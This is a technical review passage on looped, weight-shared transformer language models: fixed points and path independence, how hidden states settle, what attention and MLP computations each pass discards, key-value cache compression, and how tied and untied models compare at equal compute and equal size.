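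Whether a model needs to receive the pass number seems to depend on its design. *TextNCA* (2026) describes a text model that repeatedly updates each token using local attention. Removing its learned pass embeddings raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 60.3 to 82.7, and replacing them with a fixed pattern of sine waves raised it to 119.5. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), by contrast, looped models showed the same pattern of results with and without pass embeddings. Accuracy on familiar problems levelled off after about two passes, while accuracy on unfamiliar ones kept rising up to about 36 passes.

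Pass embeddings may also have little effect when a model has them. In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) studied a 543-million-parameter model with two blocks that each run four times, with a separate embedding for every run. They compared running the first block eight times with only its first embedding to a version that went through all four of the block's embeddings. Using all four made predictions slightly worse, by 2.8% of the total improvement that depth seemed to bring. Adding the second block, which has its own parameters, accounted for 54.8% of that improvement. The first block's passes were therefore interchangeable with respect to their embeddings, though the state still changed between passes.

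A looped model can report which pass produced a result only if something distinguishes the passes. A pass embedding or a counter in the state could do this, but a counter has to keep changing, so it can't work once the state has stopped changing.

### Fixed points and path independence

A state $h^*$ is a fixed point for an injected input $e$ if another pass leaves it unchanged:

$$h^* = F(h^*, e)$$

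*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. If each pass replaces $x$ with $(x+1)/2$, starting at 0 gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, ..., while starting at 9 gives 5, 3, 2, .... Both sequences approach 1. If each pass instead replaces $x$ with $x+1$, the result always depends on the starting value and the number of passes.

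Anil and colleagues call a computation path independent if, for a given input, it ends in the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. That behaviour may be a fixed point or a repeating cycle. But a computation can settle at a fixed point from every start without being path independent. For example, if each pass replaces $x$ with $\tanh(2x)$, every positive start leads to about 0.96 and every negative start to about −0.96, so the final state depends only on the sign of the start.

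To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues ran a network on two inputs until it settled, then ran it again on each input, starting from the other's final state. They then computed the cosine similarity between each input's two final states. A score near 1 means the network returned to the same state despite the different start. On mazes of 13 × 13 squares, after training on 9 × 9, one network scored 1.00 and solved every maze. Another scored 0.32 and solved 87%. When the researchers searched for starting states that would cause wrong answers, the second network's accuracy fell to zero, while the first's stayed at 100%.

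Starting half the training examples from random noise and varying the number of passes each increased path independence and improved accuracy on harder problems. Penalising agreement between final states from different starts reduced both. Huginn-0125 was trained with random starts and varying numbers of passes, so it is likely to be path independent.

A path-independent network needs input injection for its answer to depend on the input. Without injection, the input enters only through the starting state, and a path-independent network ends in the same place from every start. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, extends this to looped networks with several fixed points. For almost all parameter settings, a network without injection has at most countably many fixed points, and the input can only determine which one the network reaches, as the sign of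 $x$ does in the example with $\tanh$. Injection makes the function that the core applies depend on the input, so the fixed points can shift continuously with the input.

### Which language models settle

Whether the state returns to a fixed point after a small disturbance depends on how the disturbance grows or shrinks. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) explains this for a state with one dimension. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance from the fixed point after $t$ passes, $a$ the share of the old state that the design carries over, and $f'(h^*)$ the rate at which the core's own contribution changes with the state. Then

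$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (a + f'(h^*))\,\delta_t$$

and the disturbance dies out if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. A factor of 0.5 leaves about a thousandth of the disturbance after ten passes. With many dimensions, a matrix called the Jacobian takes the place of this factor. Its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, has to be below 1 for every small disturbance to die out.

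Blayney and colleagues ran four looped models for 128 passes on 256 grade-school mathematics problems and measured how far the state after each layer was from its value on the last pass. The state settled quickly in Huginn-0125, Retrofitted Llama and Parcae, but kept drifting in Ouro. In the three models that settled, each layer of the core has its own fixed point, so the state still changes within a pass but goes through the same cycle on every pass. Attention patterns settle along with the state.

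Geiping and colleagues observed that some of Huginn-0125's states circle or slide steadily instead of settling. Blayney and colleagues found this at only about 0.02% of tokens, and at 0.14% when they placed a long description of the model's character before the problem. These figures depend on thresholds they chose by eye.

Ouro drifts partly because it lacks input injection. In randomly initialised 12-layer models, every design was unstable without injection, and adding it stabilised most of them. Ouro's arrangement of normalisation remained unstable even with injection, so adding injection alone might not stop the drift.

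For the models with a plain residual sum, Blayney and colleagues write the step from one pass to the next as

$$h_{t+1} = Ah_t + Be + R(h_t, e)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are matrices and $R$ contains everything nonlinear. Without injection, $A$ simply copies the old state and has a spectral radius of exactly 1. In Retrofitted Llama, the radius was 0.48 after training. Leaving out $R$ makes this an approximation, and it doesn't apply to Ouro or Huginn-0125, which normalise the stream.

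A controlled experiment supports the role of the radius. Blayney and colleagues trained 140-million-parameter versions of Parcae with up to 16 passes, replacing $A$ with a single number between 0.25 and 1. When the number was 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 passes, but predictions remained steady with smaller values.

Dau and colleagues reached a compatible result for Huginn-0125 by a different method. It was the only one of the five models and checkpoints they tested that brought disturbed states closer together. The other four, including two untied transformers, amplified disturbances. Further training with a varying number of passes did not stop the amplification, so such training does not always make a core settle.

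A model can also be useful without settling, as Ouro is after its usual four passes.

### What a settled state retains

Suppose Huginn-0125 adds 36 and 59 twice, starting from different random noise each time. In the first run, the state represents 85 for a few passes before later passes correct it to 95. In the second, it represents 95 from early on. If the model is path independent, both runs approach the same final state. The coda receives only that state at the current position, so its output could not show that the first run had corrected a mistake.

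A settled state can still contain intermediate results. In an addition problem, for example, the core could keep the carried 1 in the state alongside the answer, and the coda could read both. But the carried 1 would be there because it follows from the input, regardless of the intermediate states in that run. A report based on the settled state could therefore give correct steps for the problem but be wrong about the order in which the model computed them, or about how long it held a wrong value.

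Real models run for a limited number of passes, so some trace of the route may remain. If a disturbance shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per pass, about 3% of it is left after 32 passes. At 0.5 per pass, less than a billionth is left, which is too little for a later layer to use. Storing the keys and values of earlier passes does not prevent this loss if later tokens' states also settle. An early pass at a later token can read the keys and values stored by an early pass at a previous token, but their effect on the later token's state fades over its remaining passes.

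Ouro avoids this loss. It has no input injection, so its state has to carry the question from pass to pass, and a drifting state can keep information about earlier states. Later passes may still overwrite the results of earlier steps, so Ouro doesn't necessarily keep a usable record of them.

The small models in *Inside the Loop* lose their intermediate results gradually. After the walk moves past a node, a probe can still read that node well for about two more passes. But the output head gives all the passed nodes together no more than a tenth of its probability, so they have little effect on the model's answer. *Inside the Loop* tested whether the current node matters by replacing the state at the answer position with the state from a walk with a different start. The model then finished the copied walk, and in two of three training runs it did so every time if the copy came after the second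 pass or later.

### Repairing a corrupted state

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* tests whether a looped model keeps a change to its state. After the model has solved a position, the paper replaces the state there with a different one, runs the remaining passes, and checks the answer at that position. The score, called self-damage, is near 0 if the model restores the correct answer and near 1 if the change persists.

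| Model | Passes allowed for $n$ positions | Self-damage |
|---|---|---|
| $A_5$ | $n$ | 0.02 |
| Four objects | About $\log_2 n + 3$ | 0.95 |
| Four objects | $n/2$ | 0.96 |
| All reorderings of five objects | $n$ | 0.99 |

The $A_5$ model repaired nearly all the damage within a pass. The others appear to compute each answer once and then carry it unchanged. A second experiment moved the states of all the solved positions from one sequence into a run on another. The first of the models trained on four objects kept 97% to 100% of the transplanted answers. The $A_5$ model kept 2% and returned to the correct answers for the sequence it was running on at 99% of positions.

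Repair makes a model more reliable, but after the $A_5$ model has restored an answer, its output no longer shows that there was interference. In the other models the wrong value survives, so a later layer could in principle detect the error by comparing that value with the input. The experiment did not test whether any layer does this. Only one of the models tested repaired its state, so weight sharing does not by itself make a model do so.

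### Measuring passes before the state settles

Researchers often compare passes by skipping one or by measuring how similar their states and Jacobians are. Once the state reaches a fixed point, where $F(h^*, e) = h^*$, skipping a pass changes nothing, and every later pass has the same state, attention patterns and Jacobian. A model that carries out five different steps and then stays at a fixed point until pass 16 would therefore look the same on its last ten passes as a model that reaches one on the first pass.

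*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* reports on 64 small models that had perfect accuracy on inputs of the training length but ranged from 0% to 100% on longer ones. Skipping one pass never changed a correct answer in any of the 50 models that solved enough examples for the test, and the Jacobians of neighbouring passes were highly similar throughout. No measure of similarity between passes separated the models that handled longer inputs from those that failed.

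A more informative measure is the first pass after which the decoded answer at a position stops changing. If this pass number grows in proportion to input length, the model works through the positions in order. If it stays constant, the model uses a shortcut. In 16 training runs on reorderings of four objects, the number of positions solved per pass had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy on longer inputs, compared with −0.02 for the similarity of neighbouring states. On $A_5$, however, similarity did distinguish runs that were still computing from runs that had collapsed early.

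Huginn-0125's Jacobian lenses for passes 8 and 12 are almost identical, but they would be if the state had nearly settled by pass 8, whatever the earlier passes did. To find out whether the core processes the state in the same way before the state settles, researchers would have to compare the first few passes with one another.

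## What each pass computes and does not pass on

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, but later layers don't receive the attention patterns and MLP activations that produced it. A looped model could describe an earlier pass more reliably if that pass left a record of how it reached its result.

### One layer in numbers

An example layer has 8,192 MLP units and, like Ouro 1.4B, a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per token and 16 attention heads. Each head uses queries, keys and values of 128 numbers each. At the 1,000th token of a text, it gives one weight to each of the 1,000 tokens so far.

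| Quantity | Count at this token | Where it remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 16 × 128 = 2,048 | Nowhere |
| Keys | 16 × 128 = 2,048 | Key-value cache |
| Values | 16 × 128 = 2,048 | Key-value cache |
| Attention weights | 16 × 1,000 = 16,000 | Nowhere |
| Attention output | 2,048 | Residual stream, as part of the sum |
| MLP activations | 8,192 | Nowhere |
| MLP output | 2,048 | Residual stream, as part of the sum |

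The 16,000 attention weights affect the rest of the model only through the attention output, and the 8,192 activations only through the MLP output. The layer adds both outputs to one vector of 2,048 numbers. The number of attention weights grows with the length of the text, so at the 10,000th token the same layer computes 160,000 of them, while the vector still has 2,048 numbers.

One pass through 24 such layers computes about 581,000 attention weights and activations at the 1,000th token, and four passes compute about 2.3 million. Each new pass receives 2,048 numbers at that position.

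### Different patterns with the same output

A head's output is an average, and different weights can give the same average. Suppose a head reads three tokens whose values are single numbers:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| First pattern | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Second pattern | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |

The first pattern draws mainly on token 2 and the second mainly on tokens 1 and 3, but later layers receive the number 2 in both cases. An ordinary head can produce both patterns. With keys of 1, 0 and 1 for the three tokens, a query of about −2.08 gives the first and one of about 0.69 gives the second.

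In the larger layer, each head's output has 128 numbers and its pattern has 1,000 weights. Fixing the output and requiring the weights to sum to one imposes at most 129 conditions, which leaves at least 871 independent ways to change the weights slightly without changing the output. A head can't produce most of the resulting patterns, because its keys and its 128-number query determine the weights. A reader with the query and all the keys could therefore recompute the pattern exactly, but the model caches the keys and discards the query.

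Some of the information in the MLP activations is also lost. The output matrix turns 8,192 activations into 2,048 numbers, so the activations could change in at least 6,144 independent directions without affecting the output. If two hidden units write equally strongly in the same direction, activations of 3 and 1 give the same output as activations of 1 and 3. Later layers could not distinguish these cases, even if one unit responded to a wrong sum and the other to a misspelled word.

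A model can learn to pass on some of this information explicitly. In the sentence about the keys to the cabinet, a head at "cabinet" that attends to "keys" could copy only the fact that the subject is plural. If the values also contain the word's identity or position, the head could copy those too, and later layers could then read where the information came from. Next-token training encourages this only when knowing the source helps to predict the text.

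The layers of an untied transformer also compute queries, attention patterns and activations, discard them, and pass on the same kind of sum, so looping does not cause this loss.

### Recomputing a pattern

Looping does allow a layer to compute nearly the same pattern again. Once the state has almost stopped changing, the layer applies the same matrices to nearly the same input, so its attention weights must also be nearly the same. Blayney and colleagues prove this with an upper limit on how far a pattern can change from one pass to the next. Let $X_t$ be the matrix of normalised inputs to a head on pass $t$, with one row per token, and $P_t$ the head's attention pattern. Then

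$$\|P_t - P_{t-1}\| \le L\,\frac{2B\kappa}{\sqrt{d}}\,\|X_t - X_{t-1}\|$$

The double bars denote the size of a matrix. $B$ is an upper limit on the size of the inputs, $\kappa$ is the size of the product of the query and key matrices, and $d$ is the length of a key. $L = 1/2$ is the largest factor by which the softmax can scale a difference. The attention pattern therefore changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the layer's inputs.

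The proof starts from the raw attention scores, which are $X_tMX_t^\top/\sqrt{d}$, where $M$ is the product of the query and key matrices. With $\Delta = X_t - X_{t-1}$, the difference between the scores on two passes is

$$\frac{\Delta M X_t^\top + X_{t-1}M\Delta^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Each of the two terms is at most $B\kappa$ times the size of $\Delta$, which gives the factor of 2 in the bound. This step needs shared weights, because if the two layer applications had different matrices $M$, their scores could differ even for identical inputs.

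The bound is loose. Suppose $\kappa = 1$ and each of 1,000 inputs has 2,048 numbers with a root mean square of 1. If we measure size as the square root of the sum of squares, $B$ is about 1,431, and the bound allows the pattern to change by up to about 126 times as much as the inputs. Two patterns over 1,000 tokens can never differ by more than about 45, so the bound is uninformative unless a pass changes the inputs by less than about 0.025% of their size. It implies that patterns settle when the state does, but how similar they are before that has to be measured.

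Blayney and colleagues compared the attention patterns of every pair of layer applications over eight passes in their four looped models. Each layer's pattern was most similar to the same layer's patterns on other passes. This held even for Ouro, whose state does not settle, although its attention patterns drifted when it ran for many more passes.

Recomputing an attention pattern does not preserve a record of the earlier one. Suppose a head attends mainly to "keys" on pass 8 and again on pass 9. Each time, it uses the attention weights to form an average and then discards them. No layer takes these weights as input, so the repetition does not make them any easier to report. It does give the model another chance to extract the same information from the same tokens.

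On early passes, the layer usually can't reproduce its earlier attention pattern, because the state that produced it has changed. In models that settle, the state changes most on these passes, and patching experiments show that changes in a head's pattern can select different steps of a problem. To use its first-pass pattern on the fourth pass, a model would have to rebuild it from whatever the state still contains.

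In *Hybrid Latent Attention for Looped Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a linear regression could recover keys from earlier passes in Ouro 1.4B. The regression used a layer's input for a token on the fourth pass to predict the keys that the same layer had computed for that token on earlier passes. It explained 93% of the variance in the keys from the third pass, 80% from the second and 66% from the first. It predicted the values less well. The researchers fitted these maps themselves, and the model need not contain anything like them. Rebuilding a first-pass attention pattern would also require the first-pass query.

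### Recoverable information and used information

One objection is that the discarded quantities can be recovered. If the computation involves no randomness, anyone with the parameters and the input can rerun the model and obtain every attention pattern and activation. If the final state determines the input, it therefore also determines everything else the model computed.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in ordinary decoder-only transformers, with probability one, no two different prompts within the context length give the same final state at the last token. The mapping from prompts to these states is therefore injective. The theorem assumes random initial parameters drawn from a continuous distribution, smooth activation functions such as GELU, and a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between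 zero and one.

The proof considers the squared distance between the final states of two different prompts as a function of the model's parameters. Because every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, this distance is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random initialisation has probability zero of landing in. One choice of parameters that gives the two prompts different final states rules out the first case. If the prompts differ at an early token, for example, a head at the last position can attend almost entirely to that token. Finally, the proof shows that gradient descent cannot move a continuous distribution of parameters onto a set of measure zero.

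Collisions can occur in specially constructed models, such as one in which two vocabulary items have identical embeddings, and rounding numbers to a few allowed values can also cause them. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in billions of comparisons across six language models.

The argument may extend to looped models with a fixed number of passes, since repeating a smooth layer gives another smooth function. Proving this would still require finding shared parameters that separate any two prompts. Huginn-0125 starts from random noise, so someone who recovered the prompt would also need to know the noise to rerun the computation.

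Recovering the prompt in practice requires an algorithm outside the model. Nikolaou and colleagues propose one called SIPIT, which needs the states of all tokens at some layer. It tries vocabulary items at the first position until one reproduces the observed state, keeps that item, and moves to the second position. The researchers leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the final state at the last token alone.

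Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different search on GPT-2. For each position, the search adjusts an artificial embedding by gradient descent until the model's output matches the observed state, then tests the nearest real tokens. Its most accurate setting used up to 2,000 optimisation steps per token and up to 10,000 candidates. It recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly, at 27.5 seconds per token. In a separate comparison, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts at 0.65 seconds per token.

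A transformer layer cannot carry out such a search, because it applies its matrices to the state only once. Injectivity guarantees that two states differ, but the difference may be too small or too tangled for any layer to use. Interventions such as activation patching can separately test whether a layer uses a piece of information.

Recovering the prompt would also add little for a model asked about its own processing, because the prompt is still in its context. The model lacks a record of the steps between the prompt and the answer, and working them out from the prompt would amount to solving the problem again.

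### What the key-value cache keeps

The key-value cache holds entries from every pass. Each pass reads only its own entries, so a later token on its third pass reads what earlier tokens stored on their third pass.

O'Neill and Reid (2026) point out in *Looped Latent Attention* that Ouro 1.4B runs 24 layers four times, so it needs the cache of a 96-layer model. For each token, every run of a layer stores 2,048 numbers for keys and 2,048 for values, for a total of 393,216 numbers, or 768 KiB at 16-bit precision. Chen and colleagues calculate that an 80 GB GPU can hold the cache for only five texts of 16,000 tokens.

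These entries are projections of the intermediate states, so they form a partial history of each token. A token on its third pass no longer reads the entries from its own first pass, but a later token can gather some of this history. Suppose that, in adding 36 and 59, the state at one token represents 85 on the first pass and 95 on the third. A later token could read 85 on its own first pass, carry it forward in its state, and read 95 on its third pass. If its state still represented 85 by then, its layers could in principle detect the correction. In an untied transformer, a later token can do the same through the separate caches of the lower and upper layers.

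No token can read the queries, attention patterns or MLP activations of an earlier token, because the cache doesn't contain them.

### Sharing and compressing the cache

Entries from different passes are not interchangeable in Ouro 1.4B. When O'Neill and Reid kept only those from the last pass, without retraining the model, its accuracy on the grade-school problems in GSM8K fell from 79.4% to zero. Chen and colleagues tried a milder change in which every pass read its own entries for the most recent 128 tokens and last-pass entries for older ones. On MATH500, which contains 500 harder mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 45.9% for Ouro 1.4B and from 81.1% to 73.9% for Ouro 2.6B. According to Chen and colleagues, Ouro's developers had reported only a small loss when they kept last-pass entries for generated tokens, so the damage may depend on which tokens lose their earlier entries.

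Last-pass reuse also gives the first pass at a later token direct access to what the last pass computed at an earlier one. In an ordinary transformer, such a late result can reach the first layers only through the generated text. Ouro did not learn to use this direct access in training, which may partly explain why its accuracy falls.

The entries from different passes are still similar enough to compress together. O'Neill and Reid stack the keys that one head computes for a token on all four passes, which gives 4 × 128 = 512 numbers, and store a linear summary of 96 numbers. They reduce the 512 numbers for the values to 160. Another matrix approximately reconstructs the entries for a particular pass when attention uses them. The head then stores 256 numbers per token instead of 1,024. This is the same saving as keeping only the last pass, but GSM8K accuracy stays at 80.0%, so the small differences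 between passes evidently affect the model's performance.

Values need a larger summary than keys because they keep changing for longer. This suggests that the features used to match a token with other tokens' queries settle before the content it supplies. O'Neill and Reid also found that keys settle before values in Huginn-0125. With 32 passes, compressing the model's cache 32-fold left the top prediction unchanged for 95.4% of tokens.

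Chen and colleagues compress the cache further, from 768 to 72 KiB per token, and keep exact entries for the most recent 128 tokens. MATH500 accuracy was 74.1%, less than two points below the full cache's. The first pass has its own summary because its entries are the hardest to predict from the final state. Passes 2 to 4 share a summary that is complete only after a token's fourth pass, so the second pass at a later token can also receive information from the fourth pass at an earlier one.

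Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents*, trained two four-pass models of about 150 million parameters. Each pass could use learned weights to mix its own keys and values with those from earlier passes. In the model trained without a storage penalty, each pass relied most on its own keys. In the other model, training penalised the number of separate key-value sets in use, which reduced the effective number from 3.4 to 2.5. Its later passes read more from the first pass but still drew substantially on the passes in between.

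Based on this result, Zheng and colleagues split each token's entries into a large part that all passes share and a small part specific to one layer on one pass. Other designs let later passes read first-pass entries for the whole text but their own entries only for recent tokens. Zheng and colleagues report that Z.ai's language model GLM-5.4 uses a similar arrangement. This arrangement saves memory, but later tokens cannot directly read what the later passes computed at distant positions.

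### Designs that pass on attention

Some designs give later layers part of what an ordinary layer discards. He, Ravula and colleagues (2020), in *RealFormer*, passed attention scores up through an untied transformer. Each layer adds the scores $S$ of the layer below to its own before applying the softmax:

$$\mathrm{Attn} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + S\right)V$$

Each layer then passes the new total to the layer above. In the example at the start of this section, it would pass on 16,000 extra numbers for the 1,000th token. The largest model tested, a text encoder with about a billion parameters, predicted 74.76% of masked words correctly, compared with 73.72% for the standard design. Attention also became more similar from layer to layer.

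The scores influence where the next layer attends, but they do not enter the residual stream, so an MLP cannot read them. Because the scores are a running total, a later layer also cannot separate the contributions of individual layers.

A recent looped design passes on much less. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MoTA*, observe that in a standard looped transformer, one pass can guide what the next one looks for only through the hidden state. In their design, each head in the first attention layer of the core also writes a target of two numbers for its next pass. The target $m$ is an average of learned features $w_j$ of the tokens, under the same attention weights $a_j$ that the head uses to read their values:

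$$m = \sum_j a_j w_j$$

On the next pass, the head computes its usual attention weights and then shifts them towards tokens whose features bring the average closer to the target. This comparison uses a second set of learned token features, so the information a head retrieves on one pass can change which tokens it attends to on the next.

A target can distinguish patterns that give the same ordinary output. In the three-token example above, both patterns give an output of 2, but if the feature $w_j$ were 1 for the second token and 0 for the others, the targets would be 0.8 and 0.2. With 16 heads, the layer would pass on 32 numbers for each token to summarize 16,000 weights.

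Qian and colleagues trained versions of Parcae at four sizes, from 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the targets improved average benchmark scores at every size. After further training on mathematics, the largest model scored 3.11 percentage points higher on GSM8K than the standard looped version. This is evidence that information about earlier attention can help a model select what to attend to next. It does not show that the model could describe where it had attended, since the targets only adjust attention weights in one layer.

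### Designs that keep earlier outputs separate

Another approach keeps the outputs of earlier layers apart instead of adding them all together. In Attention Residuals, which *Depth Memory* (2026) credits to the Kimi Team, the input to layer $l$ is a weighted sum

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i$$

where $v_0$ is the token's embedding and every other $v_i$ is the output of an earlier layer. To set the weights, the layer compares a learned query with each normalised output and applies a softmax. It can therefore give one earlier output a large weight and nearly ignore another. In a standard residual stream, two different histories can add up to the same vector, but here a layer could still tell them apart by reading one of the writes almost alone.

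Storing every output takes memory, so a common version sums the outputs within each block of layers and stores only the totals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses this version.

*ARLoop* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to looped transformers, giving later passes direct access to the outputs of earlier ones. With three passes, this lowered the perplexity of a 140-million-parameter model from 16.91 to 16.46. Perplexity fell slightly further, to 16.38, when each layer could read only the embedding and the three most recent blocks, which span about one and a half passes.

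Near the end of its computation, a four-pass model with access to the whole history placed 96% of its weight on the embedding and the three most recent blocks. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the outputs being similar from pass to pass. A full record of earlier passes therefore seems to be of little use for next-token prediction, but a report on what happened during the first pass might need the outputs that the shorter window excludes.

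Similar outputs also make it hard to select a particular pass. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) finds that a block's outputs on different passes receive nearly equal scores, because the scores depend on the content of the outputs. With more passes, layers also began to skip the intermediate ones. The weight on the path that goes through every pass fell from 33.7% with three passes to 0.05% with seven.

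Li and colleagues use a running summary to address the loss of results between passes. Like the small looped model for tables, their model moves its state only part of the way towards each new output. The size of the step depends on the new output's learned score relative to the scores of earlier outputs. On difficult Sudoku puzzles, they tracked the cells that each model had filled in correctly halfway through a long run. The model with the running summary later changed 2.4% of these cells to a wrong value at least once, compared with 20.9% for a model that always replaced its state with the new output.

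The summary protects correct results, but it combines the outputs of all passes into one vector, so later layers generally cannot separate each pass's contribution. Le and colleagues describe another looped design, MeSH, which adds a separate memory buffer that the model can update on every pass. None of these designs passes on the MLP activations themselves.

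## Tied and untied models at equal compute and equal size

An untied transformer can represent anything that a looped one of the same depth and width can, so any advantage of looping at that depth has to come from training. To isolate that advantage, researchers need to compare the looped model with an untied model of the same unrolled depth, because extra depth could explain any gain over a shallower one. The comparison is still uneven, however, because at equal width the untied model has more parameters.

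### Why size and compute cannot both match

Suppose a looped core has $K$ layers of width $d$ and runs $R$ times. A transformer layer has about $12d^2$ parameters, and processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter each time the layer runs. Leaving out embeddings and the attention products, a looped model with $P$ parameters needs

$$C_{\text{looped}} = 2RP$$

operations per token, and an untied model needs $C_{\text{untied}} = 2P$. At equal size, the looped model therefore does $R$ times as much computation. At equal computation, the untied model has $R$ times as many parameters. Both resources tend to improve predictions, so each comparison favours the model that has more of the unmatched one. An untied model can match the looped one in both depth and size if it is narrower, but then it does only $1/R$ of the computation.

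*LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* (2026) compares one looped model with two untied models, one at equal compute and one at equal size. The looped model has a four-layer core that runs three times, with one layer before it and two after, for an unrolled depth of 15. Both untied models also have 15 layers.

| Model | Width | Parameters | Operations per token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
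| Looped | 1,024 | 136.2 million | 545.5 million | 3.1953 |
| Untied, equal size | 768 | 136.0 million | 328.9 million | 3.2393 |
| Untied, equal compute | 1,024 | 228.5 million | 532.9 million | 3.1515 |

The loss, measured in nats, is the average of $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A difference of 0.01 nats corresponds to a change of about 1% in the typical probability. The looped model's loss is 0.044 nats lower than that of the untied model of equal size and 0.044 nats higher than that of the untied model of equal compute. The looped model's layers share one key-value cache across the core, which accounts for a small part of its loss. With separate caches, its loss was 3.1878.

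*Gated Recurrent Transformers* (Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi, 2026) traces this pattern to Kaplan and colleagues (2020), who found that models with shared layers did better at equal parameter count and worse at equal compute. At equal size, the paper's looped model had a loss of 2.76, against 2.84 for the untied model. At equal compute, the looped model had 36% to 37% of the untied model's parameters. Its loss was roughly the same as the untied model's at the smallest of three scales and 0.05 and 0.06 nats higher at the other two.

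Equal compute can also mean equal compute in training or in use, and Le and colleagues warn that matching one does not necessarily match the other. The looped model in the table processes every training text twice, once with separate caches and once with the shared one, so it took about twice as much compute to train as the untied model of equal width. When versions of this design were trained on half as many tokens to compensate, they trailed by 0.096 to 0.144 nats.

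### Gradients from every pass

Sharing weights also changes how a model learns from each example. Suppose a network computes $w_2w_1x$ from an input $x$, and both weights currently equal $w$. The output's gradient is $wx$ for each weight if they are separate parameters, but $2wx$ if they are one shared parameter, because the contributions from both uses add. With a learning rate of $\eta$, a gradient step that raises the output changes it by about $2\eta w^2x^2$ in the untied network and $4\eta w^2x^2$ in the tied one, because the shared parameter moves twice as far and affects the output through both uses.

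*DeepLoop* extends this calculation to transformers. Let $G_{t,j}$ be the update to layer $j$ that the gradient from pass $t$ would produce by itself, and $U_{r,j}$ the effect on the output of changing that layer on pass $r$. To a first approximation, one training step changes the output in proportion to

$$\sum_j \sum_{r,\,t} U_{r,j}\,G_{t,j}$$

with $r$ and $t$ each running over all $R$ passes. In an untied model, only the products with $r = t$ appear. For a core of 4 layers and 8 passes, that makes 32 products without sharing and 256 with it. The additional products connect different passes, so what an example teaches a layer on the eighth pass also changes what the layer does on the first.

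If the passes' contributions are unrelated, the additional products largely cancel and the looped model trains much like an untied one. *DeepLoop* guards against contributions that point the same way by making each layer's writes smaller relative to the existing state. An earlier rule for untied models sets the relevant ratio to $1/(2\sqrt{N})$ at unrolled depth $N$, while *DeepLoop* uses $1/(4N)$. At a depth of 32, this lowers the ratio from 0.088 to 0.008. In models the size of GPT-2 small and medium, the new rule made almost no difference with one pass and lowered the loss at every larger number of passes tested. This result would be expected if the gradients of different passes partly agree, although the experiment compared losses, not gradients.

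*SMELT* (2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward networks. At 200 million parameters, the best ordinary model had 12 layers, while the best looped model stored 12 layers and ran 18. *SMELT* suggests that shared layers can support the extra depth because they also receive gradients from later passes, which are closer to the output.

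Xiong and colleagues varied how many passes contribute gradients. Using the losses of 230 model configurations, they fitted a formula that expresses the value of looping as a number of separate copies of the core. By this formula, two passes that both contribute gradients are worth 1.91 copies. Adding two passes without gradients raises the value to only 2.05, whereas four passes that all contribute gradients are worth 2.50. In a direct test at equal training compute, models with four passes that all contributed gradients had losses 0.009 to 0.028 nats lower, at all five sizes, than models with eight passes of which only the last two contributed gradients.

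The effect of leaving out gradients through the early passes also depends on the design. *LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* compares two designs trained with up to 32 passes, one with input injection and one without. Limiting gradients to the last eight passes lowered the loss by 0.014 nats with injection but raised it by 0.076 nats without it. In the design without injection, no gradient reached the prelude when the model ran more than eight passes.

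### Language models on fresh text

To test weight sharing directly, Xiong and colleagues trained looped models with two passes and untied versions that do the same amount of computation per token but have a separate core for each pass. They also trained wider looped models with about 80% of the untied model's parameters. All models of a given size were trained on the same number of tokens, and the losses are averages over three training runs.

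| Untied parameters | Looped parameters, same width | Loss difference | Looped parameters, wider | Extra compute | Loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 million | 58 million | +0.009 | 69 million | 15% | −0.018 |
| 180 million | 115 million | +0.017 | 146 million | 22% | −0.013 |
| 360 million | 239 million | +0.013 | 289 million | 18% | −0.010 |
| 709 million | 471 million | +0.014 | 566 million | 18% | −0.005 |

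A positive difference means the looped model did worse. At the same width as the untied model, it did worse at every size, by 0.009 to 0.017 nats, but stored about a third fewer parameters. The wider looped models did better than the untied models in all twelve pairs of runs, but their advantage shrank from the smallest size to the largest.

Two passes are close to the best case for sharing. By the same formula, eight passes are equivalent to 2.8 copies of the core, and adding more passes never raises that above about 3.0. This limit is an extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 16 passes.

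In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) also compared two passes through one core with two separate cores, but tuned the training recipe separately for each design. To reach the same loss, the looped model needed 8% more training compute at their smallest budget and 6% more at a budget 100 times larger.

In *LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches*, by contrast, the gap grew as training continued. The differences below are for looped models with separate caches and a single run through each training text.

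| Width | 1.05 billion tokens | 2.10 billion tokens | 4.19 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | +0.028 | +0.044 | +0.059 |
| 512 | +0.018 | +0.032 | +0.043 |
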